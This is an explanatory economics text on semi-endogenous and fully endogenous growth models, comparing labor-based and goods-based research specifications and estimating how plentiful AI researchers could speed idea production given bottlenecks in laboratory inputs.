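S is research labor, which is constant because the population is. Suppose β and φ are both below 1. If only ideas accumulated, growth would slow, as it does in Jones's model. If only research capital accumulated, each additional machine would yield fewer ideas than the last. But new ideas raise output, which funds more research capital, and the additional capital offsets the diminishing returns to ideas.

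Because the ideas are labor-augmenting, output per person rises in proportion to A in the long run, and so does research capital if the economy invests a constant share of output in it. When K_R and A both grow at rate g, the right side of the equation grows at (β+φ)·g. The left side has to grow at g, so balanced growth requires

β + φ = 1

Returns to each of the two inputs can therefore diminish, but returns to both together must be exactly constant. If φ + β is below 1, growth slows when the population is constant, and if it is above 1, growth explodes. This is the same threshold as φ + λ = 1, with β in place of λ. The dual engine can thus sustain growth without φ = 1, but in this form it still requires an exact relation between exponents.

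This relation may be more than a coincidence, because it follows from two assumptions. The first is that twice as many identical laboratories, with twice the staff and equipment, would find twice as many ideas, so β + γ = 1. The second is that ideas make researchers more productive in exactly the way they make factory workers more productive. Research labor then enters the equation as A·S, so φ = γ and therefore β + φ = 1.

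Both assumptions are doubtful, however. Two identical laboratories may make the same discovery, which brings β + γ below 1. The second assumption rules out the easiest discoveries coming first. If φ were −2, β would have to be 3, so doubling the equipment would yield eight times as many ideas. Jones's estimate of −2 comes from an equation without research capital, so it does not test the dual engine directly, but it suggests how far the exponents could be from the required value.

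Describing an earlier research project, Growiec called it "highly unsatisfactory" to model research as using labor alone, or current spending, and promised the first formal growth model with research capital. Rivera-Batiz and Romer's model already included durable machines in research and growth at a constant population, but the machines came from the economy's general capital stock.

### The knife-edge objection

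Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, formally defines a knife-edge condition as one where every parameter value that satisfies it has values arbitrarily close by that do not. The condition φ + λ = 1 fits this definition. If λ is 0.7, φ must be exactly 0.3, not 0.299. No data set could rule out such a small deviation, yet it determines whether growth eventually fades, continues or explodes.

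Defenders of fully endogenous growth often reply that every model with balanced growth contains a linear equation somewhere. In semi-endogenous models, it is the population equation, dL/dt = n·L, in which births are proportional to population. Jones called this proportionality a biological fact of nature. Robert Solow doubted it because birth rates probably depend on population size and social conditions. A growth formula with a constant n therefore also relies on a knife-edge assumption, whether research uses labor or goods.

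Groth (2010) answers in *A review of innovation-based growth models* that some linear equations are easier to defend than others. People do have children, even if the birth rate changes, but there is no comparable reason for the exponents on research goods and ideas to add up to 1. Groth also describes models with non-renewable resources in which the linear equation merely reflects an accounting definition. These models can have fully endogenous growth without a controversial knife-edge condition, though they imply narrower limits to growth.

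Another response is to stop requiring a constant growth rate. Groth, Koch and Steger (2006), in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, propose a broader concept of "regular growth" and apply it to Jones's model with zero population growth. In the goods-based specification with φ + λ = 0.5 and a constant population, the stock of ideas never stops growing, although its growth rate approaches zero. If it initially grows at 2 percent a year, it quadruples in 100 years and is nine times its original size after 200.

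Growiec proved that a broader concept of growth cannot remove knife-edge conditions altogether, because any model that must produce a growth pattern specified in advance, exponential or not, needs at least one exact condition. This weakens the knife-edge objection as a reason to prefer one growth model over another, but it does not make φ + λ = 1 any more likely.

For forecasts over a century or so, the exponents only need to be approximately right. The table shows how the stock of ideas changes with a constant population and initial growth of 2 percent.

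| φ + λ | Growth after 100 years | Stock after 100 years | Stock after 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7 percent | 6.2 times | 357 times |
| 1 | 2 percent | 7.4 times | about 3,000 times |
| 1.1 | 2.5 percent | 9.3 times | nearly 10 million times |

After 100 years, the three economies are still fairly similar. An economist who uses φ + λ = 1 as an approximation can therefore defend a forecast for this century, but not the claim that growth will continue forever. Even the forecast requires φ + λ to be close to 1. If λ = 1 and φ = −2, so that φ + λ = −1, growth would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent in 25 years.

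Economists disagree about whether real economies are close to a knife-edge. Dalgaard and Kreiner see no justification for dismissing fully endogenous growth as an implausible special case that conflicts with the evidence. In some models, research spreads over more and more product lines, and in 2010 Growiec cited studies in which the exact condition for fully endogenous growth in these models held at least approximately. Herzer later reviewed 17 studies that tested such models against semi-endogenous ones. Many of them supported fully endogenous growth, but Herzer found statistical or measurement problems in all of them. Herzer's own tests, on the United States and 19 other rich countries from 1980 to 2014, favored semi-endogenous growth.

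Cozzi (2023), in *Semi-Endogenous or Fully Endogenous Growth?*, asks what happens if Jones's semi-endogenous mechanism operates alongside a fully endogenous one, which depends only on the share of people in research, not on their number. If ideas cannot grow without the semi-endogenous mechanism, it alone determines long-run growth. Cozzi's test for this condition is whether, at any given stock of ideas, fewer researchers always produce fewer new ideas. The fully endogenous mechanism alone fails this test, because halving the population would leave the research share, and therefore the number of new ideas, unchanged.

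If the economy can grow without the semi-endogenous mechanism, whether long-run growth is fully endogenous depends on population growth. Suppose that the fully endogenous mechanism alone yields growth of 1 percent, and that λ = 1 and φ = −2 in the semi-endogenous mechanism. Under Cozzi's formula, long-run growth is fully endogenous as long as the population grows by less than 3 percent a year. If the semi-endogenous mechanism uses research goods instead of labor, the limit falls to 2 percent, because the feedback between output and research makes that mechanism stronger.

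Cozzi's result does not depend on exactly how the two mechanisms combine, but the fully endogenous mechanism still requires the exact parameter values that Jones objected to in 1998. In all of Cozzi's combinations, ideas become harder to find over time, even where long-run growth is fully endogenous. Falling research productivity is therefore not enough to show that growth will eventually depend on population.

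## Why past data hardly tell the two specifications apart

At the same value of φ, the labor-only and goods-based specifications imply different long-run growth rates. But economists infer φ from the history of research and productivity, and the value they get depends on the specification they assume. If they fit both specifications to the same history, most of the difference in growth rates disappears.

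### Two equations with the same history

Suppose again that output is Y = A·L and that the economy spends a share s of it on research. If the same share of the population does research, research labor is S = s·L, and research goods are

R = s·Y = (s·L)·A = S·A

Let φ_G be the spillover exponent in the goods-based equation. Substituting for R gives

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^φ_G = δ·S^λ·A^(φ_G+λ)

The right side is the labor-only equation with φ = φ_G + λ. A goods-based economy with exponent φ − λ therefore has the same path of ideas as a labor-only economy with exponent φ.

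With λ = 1, an exponent of −3 in the goods-based equation matches −2 in the labor-only one. If the stock of ideas doubles while S stays constant, the labor-only equation yields a quarter as many new ideas a year. In the goods-based equation, each unit of research goods yields an eighth as many new ideas, but the research budget doubles, so the total also falls to a quarter. Long-run growth is n/(1+2) = n/3 in the labor-only economy and n/(1+3−1) = n/3 in the goods-based one. The thresholds for explosive growth are also the same, because φ_G + λ exceeds 1 exactly when φ does.

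Comparing the two specifications at φ = −2 therefore means comparing economies with different pasts, one with long-run growth of 0.33 percent and the other with 0.5 percent.

As long as output is proportional to A, the two paths match at every date, even while the research share is changing. With ordinary capital, they match exactly only when the ratio of capital to output is constant, and the gap between the exponents is no longer the same. In the earlier example, where the capital exponent is 1/3 and output per person rises with A^1.5 in the long run, a goods-based exponent of −3.5 matches φ = −2.

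The rapid growth of non-labor research inputs in the Census Bureau data does not settle which specification is correct either. Laboratories in a richer economy can afford more of everything, including equipment, whether or not the extra equipment yields more ideas.

### Dividing research spending by the wage

The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). For most industries they had figures for research spending, which covers equipment and materials as well as salaries. In a 2017 working paper of the same title, they explained how to convert such figures into a number of researchers.

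The derivation starts from the original lab-equipment equation, dA/dt = δ·R, and a production function with capital, Y = K^α·(A·L)^(1−α). Dividing the production function by Y^α and rearranging gives

Y = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α))·A·L

Research goods are R = s·Y. Substituting and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = δ·(K/Y)^(α/(1−α))·s·L

On a balanced growth path, the ratio of capital to output, K/Y, is constant, so growth is constant if the population, L, and the share of output spent on research, s, are constant. Although research uses goods in this specification, s·L has the same role as the number of researchers in Romer's equation.

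Dividing spending by the wage recovers this term. If the wage w is a fixed fraction ω of output per worker, then R/w = s·L/ω. Bloom and colleagues call R/w the number of effective researchers, or the number the whole research budget could hire. They define research productivity as the growth rate of A divided by this number. If growth is fully endogenous, research productivity is constant in the long run under both the labor-only and the lab-equipment specifications.

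Dividing growth by R itself would be a misleading test. In the earlier example of steady 2 percent growth, research spending doubles from 3,000 to 6,000 units along with the stock of designs, so growth per unit of spending halves. But wages also double, so the number of effective researchers and research productivity both stay the same.

### What effective researchers measure

The number of effective researchers is the research budget divided by scientists' salaries, so it can differ from the number of scientists employed. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence* gives an example in which scientists' salaries, adjusted for inflation, rise from $20,000 in 1950 to $80,000 in 2000, while an industry's research budget rises from $20 million to $80 million. The industry has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the budget pays salaries, it employs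 500 scientists in both years, while the other half, spent on equipment and materials, quadruples from $10 million to $40 million.

Each scientist's equipment can therefore improve as the economy grows, even if the number of effective researchers stays constant. In the example, a scientist has $20,000 of equipment and materials a year in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000. Bloom and colleagues test whether 500 scientists with four times the equipment can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate.

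In Clancy's example, the number of effective researchers is always twice the number of scientists, because salaries are always half the budget. If salaries had fallen to a quarter of the budget by 2000, the industry would still have had 1,000 effective researchers, but only 250 scientists. Dividing research spending by the wage therefore gives a reliable index of research labor only while labor's share of that spending is stable.

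In the United States, labor's share of research spending seems to have been fairly stable. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues compare spending divided by the wage with the number of full-time-equivalent researchers, and the two series are very similar. This suggests that either series is a reasonable measure of research effort, but it also makes it hard to choose between the specifications. To separate the effect of labor from that of goods, an economist needs periods in which one moved without the other.

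### Falling research productivity

For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure new ideas by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor and capital do not explain. They measure research spending as investment in intellectual property, mostly research and development but also software, books, music and films, and divide it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

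By this measure, the number of effective researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3 percent a year, while productivity growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year. At about that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

Computer chips are the most famous case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or 35 percent growth a year. By 2014, maintaining that rate took 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by 6.8 percent a year. The factor of 18 depends on which firms' spending counts as chip research, but the alternatives for the whole industry range from 8 to 26, and research productivity fell under all of them.

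Bloom and colleagues get φ from these numbers by setting λ = 1 and dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the growth rate of A. The result, which they call β, equals 1 − φ. For chips, 7 percent divided by 35 percent gives β = 0.2 and φ = 0.8. For the whole economy, research productivity falls by about 5 percent a year while A grows by little more than 1.5 percent, so β is above 3. Chip research has much weaker diminishing returns than research in general. Its productivity fell faster because the industry expanded its research very quickly.

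The working paper puts β for the whole economy at 3.4, but 3.1 is more widely used, including in forecasts of AI-driven growth. A β of 3.1 gives φ = −2.1, close to Jones's rough value of −2. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from 3.1, then switches to Bloom and colleagues' alternative of β = 2.4 with λ = 3/4 to allow for duplicated work. The switch matters little for long-run growth, which depends on the ratio λ/β, because that ratio only falls from 0.32 to 0.31. If AI makes the number of effective researchers grow fivefold a year, as the paper assumes, technology reaches about 50 times its starting level after a decade, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace.

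### How the deflator changes φ

The exponent depends on what economists divide research spending by, and even the choice of wage measure changes it noticeably. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, in which case graduate earnings understate how fast the wage of an equally able researcher has risen. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with wages that grow 1 percentage point faster, and again with GDP per person in place of wages.

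Dividing research spending by the price of goods would change the result in the other direction. Real research spending grows faster than the number of effective researchers, by the growth rate of real wages, so measured research productivity falls faster. If real wages rise in proportion to A, the change of deflator adds exactly 1 to β.

| Research spending divided by | Yearly fall in US research productivity | β | Implied exponent |
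|---|---|---|---|
| College earnings | 5.1 percent | 3.1 | −2.1 |
| College earnings, growing 1 point faster | 4.1 percent | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| GDP per person | 4.4 percent | 2.6 | −1.6 |
| Price of goods, if real wages rise with A | about 6.7 percent | 4.1 | −3.1 |

The last row is calculated from the first rather than estimated separately. Its exponent is φ_G, which belongs in the goods-based equation, while the other three belong in the labor-only equation. The first row's φ of −2.1 and the last row's φ_G of −3.1 differ by λ = 1, as in the equivalence result. Fully endogenous growth requires φ = 1 in Romer's equation and φ_G = 0 in the original lab-equipment model, so both values are 3.1 too low.

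An economist who estimates the exponent with one deflator and uses it in the other equation gets the wrong long-run growth rate. With population growth of 1 percent, both equations give long-run growth of 0.32 percent when each uses its own exponent. Putting −2.1, the exponent estimated from effective researchers, into the goods-based equation gives 0.48 percent. That exponent already includes the benefit of a growing equipment budget, so the goods-based equation counts it twice. The opposite mistake, putting −3.1 into the labor-only equation, gives 0.24 percent.

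The distinction also affects arguments about explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) takes a λ/β of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' data and uses it in a model where research input rises with output. Explosive growth is possible in that model if the sum of this ratio and the returns to scale on inputs that the economy can accumulate, such as machines, is more than 1, so those returns must exceed 0.68. The ratio of 0.32 is appropriate if output buys AI researchers and research needs nothing else. If research instead uses output as the lab-equipment specification describes, the same data give a ratio of 1/4.1, or 0.24, and the returns must exceed 0.76.

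### Patents per research input

All these estimates infer the number of ideas from productivity or some other measure of technological performance, and Clancy points out that none of the studies in this debate counts ideas directly. Total factor productivity can change for reasons that have little to do with technology. Clancy cites Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes part of the US slowdown since 2000 to consumers' shift towards services and to workers moving less often between regions.

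In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) study separately how much research it takes to get an idea and how much growth follows from an idea. They use patents to count ideas, and link them to a panel of every private-sector firm with employees in the United States from 1977 to 2021. Their aggregate data look much like those of Bloom and colleagues. Research spending tripled, while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

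They use four measures of research input, partly because the government's research surveys mostly cover large manufacturers, whose share of patents has declined. The measures are research spending, payroll at research laboratories, payroll at a wider group of management and professional establishments, and the firm's total payroll.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. Among publicly listed firms, which Bloom and colleagues had also studied, the number of patents per dollar fell. But the ratio rose for these firms too when Fort and colleagues weighted patents by citations from other firms or counted only breakthrough patents.

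They also estimate how a firm's patenting varies with its research spending. In the late 1970s, a 1 percent increase in spending was associated with 0.26 percent more patents, and by the mid-2010s with 0.48 percent more. These are correlations, not causal effects, but they are estimated within firms, so they do not simply reflect a changing mix of firms. The researchers also test whether firms patent less over time after accounting for research inputs, and find a significant, lasting decline in only two of 18 specifications.

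The relationship between a firm's patents and its growth has not weakened either. The part of growth that patents do not explain has declined, particularly after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. Changes in regulation or market structure could also explain the decline.

This affects any estimate of φ based on productivity. Suppose three times as much research yields three times as many ideas, but weaker competition cuts the output gain from each idea by two-thirds. Output growth stays the same, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it falls by two-thirds. Under their method, the whole fall would count as ideas becoming harder to find, although researchers find them as easily as before. Fort and colleagues also object that the method yields a different β for each sector and period, so the equation can always match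 the data. In the working paper, estimates for individual crops range from −0.9 to 7.2.

Taken at face value, the patent counts imply a φ far above −2. If λ = 1, a rise in patents per researcher would mean that φ is above 0. But it would not show that φ is as high as 1, so growth could still be semi-endogenous.

In the goods-based equation, the same reading implies explosive growth. If λ = 1 and each real dollar of research buys more ideas as the stock grows, φ_G is above 0 and φ_G + λ is above the threshold for such growth. US growth has not accelerated, so patents cannot be a steady count of ideas that each raise output as the model assumes. Firms may patent smaller inventions than they used to, although the stable link between patents and firm growth is evidence against this. Patents also cover only some ideas, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that ideas outside the patent system could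 matter more for growth and be getting harder to find.

A φ of −2 is therefore best understood as a summary of how US research and productivity moved together between 1930 and 2015, including the effects of anything else that held productivity back. Other economists attribute the fall in research productivity to the inputs. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk point to a shortage of research capital, and Ekerdt and Wu point to the kind of workers who move into research as it expands. If much of the decline has causes outside the search for ideas, AI researchers might find new ideas more easily than φ = −2 implies, but those ideas would not necessarily raise output as much as past ones did.

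### When research labor and output diverge

The two specifications imply the same past growth as long as R = S·A, meaning that research goods per researcher rise in step with the stock of ideas. Small departures from this relationship occur, for example when a country admits many foreign scientists, but they are hard to detect in the data. If research goods per researcher were 10 percent above the usual level for a given stock of ideas, the goods-based equation would predict growth of 2.2 percent where the labor-only equation predicts 2 percent. US productivity growth varies by more than this difference of 0.2 percentage points from one decade to the next.

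AI could break the relationship by a much larger margin. Suppose two economies have identical histories before AI and both grow at 2 percent, with λ = 1. One follows the labor-only specification with φ = −2, and the other follows the goods-based specification with φ_G = −3. If AI suddenly multiplies research labor by ten while output and the research budget stay the same, growth jumps to 20 percent in the labor-only economy and stays at 2 percent in the goods-based one. If AI instead doubles output by automating factories and offices, without adding research labor, growth stays at 2 percent in the labor-only economy and jumps to 4 percent in the goods-based one.

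In the data behind φ = −2, each additional effective researcher came with the usual amount of equipment. When *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies a similar estimate to AI researchers whose number grows fivefold a year, its forecast follows directly only if labor is the input that matters. Under the lab-equipment specification, research goods would have to grow about as fast for the forecast to hold. An economy that spends 3 percent of its output on research could raise that spending at most 33-fold by giving up everything else. At fivefold growth a year, it would reach that limit in a little over two years unless output also surged.

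## Research labor and research goods as substitutes or complements

The two economies in the last example respond so differently to AI because each has only one research input. Most real laboratories probably fall between these extremes. Ten times as many chemists in the same building could run the instruments all night and plan their experiments more carefully, but they probably wouldn't make ten times as many discoveries. Mixed specifications, which treat labor and goods as separate inputs, can represent such cases.

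In a mixed specification, R no longer includes staff costs and covers only laboratories' other purchases, such as equipment, materials, energy and computing.

### The constant-elasticity form

The idea production function is still dA/dt = δ·X^λ·A^φ, but the research input X now combines labor and goods:

X = [a·S^ρ + (1−a)·R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Economists use the same formula for labor and capital in factories. It is easiest to read if S and R are expressed as multiples of their current levels, so that S, R and X all equal 1 today. Doubling both inputs always doubles X.

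The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If researchers' wages fall by 1 percent relative to the price of research goods, a laboratory that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of labor to goods by σ percent. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the ratio rises by less than the relative wage falls, so labor's share of the budget shrinks. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and labor's share grows.

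The formula has three well-known special cases:

- Fixed proportions (σ = 0): X is the smaller of S and R. If every researcher needs a microscope, a researcher without one adds nothing.
- Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1): X = S^a·R^(1−a). One percent more labor raises X by a percent, however much labor there already is.
- Perfect substitutes (σ infinite): X = a·S + (1−a)·R. Another researcher always adds the same amount, even in an empty laboratory.

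Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, use the Cobb-Douglas case for their main results and the general form as a check. The choice of form matters because research capital in their model grows about twice as fast as the number of scientists in the long run, so the ratio of capital to scientists keeps rising. If capital is a poorer substitute for scientists than they assumed, research will become less capital-intensive than their estimates imply.

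The share parameter a is labor's share of research costs at the starting point, if laboratories pay each input what it adds at the margin. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reports a labor share of around two-thirds in US and OECD statistics, which suggests a = 2/3. (Charles Jones, who revised Romer's model, is a different economist.) Labor's share changes as the inputs change, unless σ is exactly 1. Growiec and colleagues write their version of the formula in terms of indexed inputs because a would otherwise depend on the units, such as whether an economist counts researchers singly or in thousands.

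An input is essential if research without it yields nothing. Labor and goods are both essential when σ is 1 or less, and neither is when σ is above 1. With σ = 2 and a = 2/3, for instance, a laboratory that lost all its equipment would still have 44 percent of its former research input. But even an essential input need not limit research tightly. In the Cobb-Douglas case, enough labor can make up for any shortage of goods, as long as there are some.

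### The ceiling on what labor can add

Suppose research goods stay at their current level, R = 1, while research labor grows without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so S^ρ shrinks towards zero as S grows. The labor term disappears from the formula, and X approaches

(1−a)^(1/ρ)

This is the largest factor by which labor alone can raise the research input. With σ = 0.75 (so ρ = −1/3) and a = 2/3, the ceiling is (1/3)^(−3) = 27. A σ of 0.75 is the middle of the range that Growiec and colleagues estimate for the United States. The table shows X when research labor grows but research goods do not, with a = 2/3 in all the mixed cases.

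| Specification | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Labor × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-only | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| Perfect substitutes | 7 | 67 | 667 | none |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 4.6 | 21.5 | 100 | none |
| σ = 0.75 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 27 |
| σ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Lab equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first tenfold increase in labor raises the research input X by similar amounts with σ = 0.75 and in the Cobb-Douglas case. After the third, X is more than six times as large in the Cobb-Douglas case as with σ = 0.75. If laboratories duplicate each other's work, so that λ is below 1, the flow of new ideas rises by less than X. With λ = 0.5, a ceiling of 27 on X implies a ceiling of 5.2 on the flow of new ideas.

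A σ of 0.5 can be interpreted in terms of time. Suppose a project takes two months of thinking followed by one month of experiments. If thinking became instantaneous, the project would still take a month, so the laboratory could complete at most three times as many projects. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Benjamin Jones cites it as an example of a strong bottleneck. With a higher σ, the laboratory can also use the extra thinking to shorten the experiments or skip some of them.

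The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. It is about 13 at σ = 0.7, 81 at σ = 0.8, and nearly 20,000 at σ = 0.9, which is hardly a constraint. The ceiling is almost as sensitive to labor's share of research costs. With σ = 0.75, it is 8 if labor's share is 50 percent and 1,000 if labor's share is 90 percent.

All these ceilings apply when the quantity of research goods is fixed. Benjamin Jones holds the budget fixed instead, which gives a higher limit. If research labor became free, a laboratory that had spent two-thirds of its budget on salaries could spend everything on goods and buy three times as many. The ceiling would rise from 27 to 81 at σ = 0.75, and from 3 to 9 at σ = 0.5. A single laboratory can buy more microscopes at the going price, but if every laboratory tried to at once, the price would probably rise until manufacturers had expanded.

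### The scarcer input

As research labor grows relative to research goods, X becomes less responsive to labor and more responsive to goods. With σ = 0.75, doubling labor from its starting level raises X by 56 percent, while doubling goods raises it by 24 percent. After a thousandfold increase in labor, another doubling of labor adds only 11 percent, while doubling goods adds 76 percent.

With labor abundant enough, X is approximately (1−a)^(1/ρ)·R, and the idea production function becomes

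dA/dt = δ·(1−a)^(λ/ρ)·R^λ·A^φ

This is the goods-based equation with a larger constant, so abundant research labor turns a mixed model with complementary inputs into a lab-equipment model. The difference in the meaning of R also disappears. If each input is still paid its marginal product, labor's share of research spending falls from 67 to 17 percent after the thousandfold increase and then continues towards zero, so nearly the whole budget goes to goods.

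Before AI, research labor was the scarcer input because research goods grew faster. If the inputs are complements, a mixed model with only human researchers gradually approaches the labor-only model, with long-run growth of λn/(1−φ). More equipment cannot prevent this. With σ = 0.75 and a fixed number of researchers, unlimited goods would raise X only 3.4-fold. The argument assumes that new ideas don't change researchers' productivity. If ideas raise it, effective labor may keep pace with goods even when the number of researchers does not.

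| Elasticity | Goods grow faster than labor | Labor grows faster than goods |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | Approaches labor-only | Approaches lab-equipment |
| σ = 1 | Both inputs keep their weight | Both inputs keep their weight |
| σ above 1 | Approaches lab-equipment | Approaches labor-only |

If research labor and research goods are complements, an economy could follow the labor-only specification for a century and then the lab-equipment specification once AI researchers become plentiful.

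### A proof and a set of proteins

Mathematics comes closest to the labor-only specification. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeros of a function used to estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams 2026) reports that Alpöge published only a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and no ordinary paper. The proof is 17.4 million lines long, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2026). A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it.

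None of this required a reagent or a measurement. Claude and the proof checkers ran on chips and electricity, but Claude's chips produced the research labor itself, so how to count them is a separate question.

AI can also take over checking, which used to require a lot of skilled labor. OpenAI used Lean to verify its 166-page proof on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) puts the same job at 132,800 hours of human work. That figure comes from a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and a guess that a research paper takes 20 times as much effort, so it could easily be several times too high, but even then the saving would be enormous. The work remaining on the Riemann proof is also labor. Williams expects mathematicians to spend months reading it for ideas they can use elsewhere.

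Protein design begins in much the same way but ends in a laboratory. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) asked two Claude models to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. The models received a long written protocol, a computing budget and 16 targets, and they made every design decision without human help. In campaigns of 24 to 48 hours, they researched the targets, ran specialized design software and returned a ranked list of 30 designs for each target.

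Two outside laboratories then made the proteins and tested whether they bound. One target clumped together under the test conditions, so the results for its 120 designs were unusable. Of the other 1,320 designs, 354 (27 percent) bound.

Lab tests were needed to tell which targets the designs would bind. Against three of the targets, almost all of Claude's designs failed, with 0 of 90, 3 of 90 and 1 of 30 binding. Yet the structure-prediction software gave these designs median confidence scores of 0.68 to 0.70, barely below the 0.72 for a target on which 54 of 90 designs bound. Shanehsazzadeh concludes that only experiments can show where a campaign has succeeded.

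Since 1,320 tests can confirm at most 1,320 binders, better design could have raised the number of confirmed binders by a factor of at most 3.7. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes a similar experiment with five targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that 35 of the 322 designs bound, so the corresponding limit is 9.2. Counting binders understates what better design could do, however, because it could also produce proteins that bind more tightly or are more useful.

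Design work can replace some of the testing. Of the designs that Claude ranked first, 49 percent bound their targets. If the laboratories had tested only the top five designs on each list, a sixth of the testing, they would still have found binders for 13 of the 14 targets that yielded any. Early binder campaigns by other groups screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs, while recent ones need tens or hundreds. Design and testing therefore need not be used in fixed proportions, but they aren't perfect substitutes, because better ranking could not have found a binder for the target where all 90 designs failed.

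Binding is also only an early step towards a drug. Shanehsazzadeh did not test whether any of the proteins had a useful effect, and a candidate medicine has to be tested in cells, animals and people. Benjamin Jones accordingly expects superintelligent AI to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics.

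### Getting more from the same laboratory

In the ceiling formula, the quality and quantity of research goods are fixed, but researchers can also work on improving the experiments themselves. To allow for this, we can replace R with B·R, where B is the productivity of research goods. As labor grows without limit, X then approaches (1−a)^(1/ρ)·B·R, so doubling B doubles the ceiling.

AI has already produced improvements of this kind. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 revise a protocol for molecular cloning, a standard technique for copying pieces of DNA, and over several rounds of experiments the model made the protocol 79 times as efficient. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the model directed an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent, so the same money buys 67 percent more of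 it.

Neither result means that B has risen nearly as much for biology as a whole. Cloning is one step among many, and a laboratory that speeds it up 79-fold still has to wait for the others. The cost reduction applies to one protein. The Decoder reports that when the researchers tried the method on 12 other proteins, a common laboratory test could detect only six of them, and that people still had to handle the reagents.

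These improvements also required experiments. The project with Ginkgo took two months and more than 36,000 tests, according to Scientific American. The automated laboratory made those tests faster and less dependent on staff, and this may be how AI helps experimental science most in the near term. But if raising B also requires research goods, abundant labor can lift the ceiling but not remove it. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes AI's slower gains in biology than in mathematics and physics to biology's dependence on laboratory work.

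### Is there a single elasticity?

A single σ for all research would average over very different activities. Even within one field, σ depends on what economists count as the goods input. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ at 2.58 with one definition of that input and at about zero with another.

Fields can also differ in a, which may explain much of the contrast between mathematics and biology. If labor accounts for 99 percent of the cost of research, the ceiling at σ = 0.75 is a million. Mathematics could then have the same elasticity as biology without mathematicians ever noticing a shortage of goods.

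Research could speed up greatly in some fields without raising productivity much across the economy. Benjamin Jones warns of a double bottleneck, in which slow steps hold back each research project and slow fields then hold back overall productivity. Making mathematical research a thousand times faster would do little for life expectancy if clinical trials took as long as before.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, may also rise over time. If a laboratory suddenly received a thousand AI researchers, they would at first queue for the same instruments. Later the laboratory might redesign its work around them, with fewer and better-chosen experiments and more simulation. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes this idea from Charles Jones, who suggested in 2003 that σ is low in the short run, when firms have to use existing methods, and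 close to 1 in the long run, after they have invented methods that suit the new mix of inputs. If σ rose from 0.5 to 1, a thousandfold increase in labor would raise the research input threefold at first and eventually a hundredfold.

How long the change takes then matters as much as σ. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganize AI research in days or weeks, where human organizations would need years or decades. This seems less likely in laboratory science, because new methods often depend on old experiments. Before the protein campaigns began, for example, Shanehsazzadeh chose the scoring method by checking it against 3,532 designs that other researchers had made and tested, so software could replace some laboratory tests only because laboratories had already run many others.

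Forethought also objects to the formula itself. With σ below 1, the formula implies that the scarcest input limits output. But researchers often have several routes to the same goal and need only one of them to work. If one route requires few experiments, they can take it and avoid the bottlenecks on the others. How much this helps depends on the goal. There are many ways to design a protein, for example, but all of them currently end with somebody making it and testing whether it binds.

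Some economists judge σ by asking whether the ceiling it implies is believable, and they reach opposite conclusions. Benjamin Jones points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much, which suggests a low σ. Forethought finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labor could speed up AI software progress less than tenfold, which suggests a σ above roughly 0.75 if a is one half. The two arguments are compatible if statistical calculation was only a small part of economics, while superintelligent AI could do almost everything in software research except run the experiments.

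Past data are a poor guide to such extremes. Forethought notes that studies of σ often cover only about a twofold variation in the ratio of labor to capital. With a = 2/3, doubling research labor raises the research input by 56 percent if σ is 0.75 and by 59 percent if σ is 1. An economist would need very precise data to detect that difference. But a thousandfold increase in labor raises the research input to 16 times its original level if σ is 0.75 and to 100 times if σ is 1.

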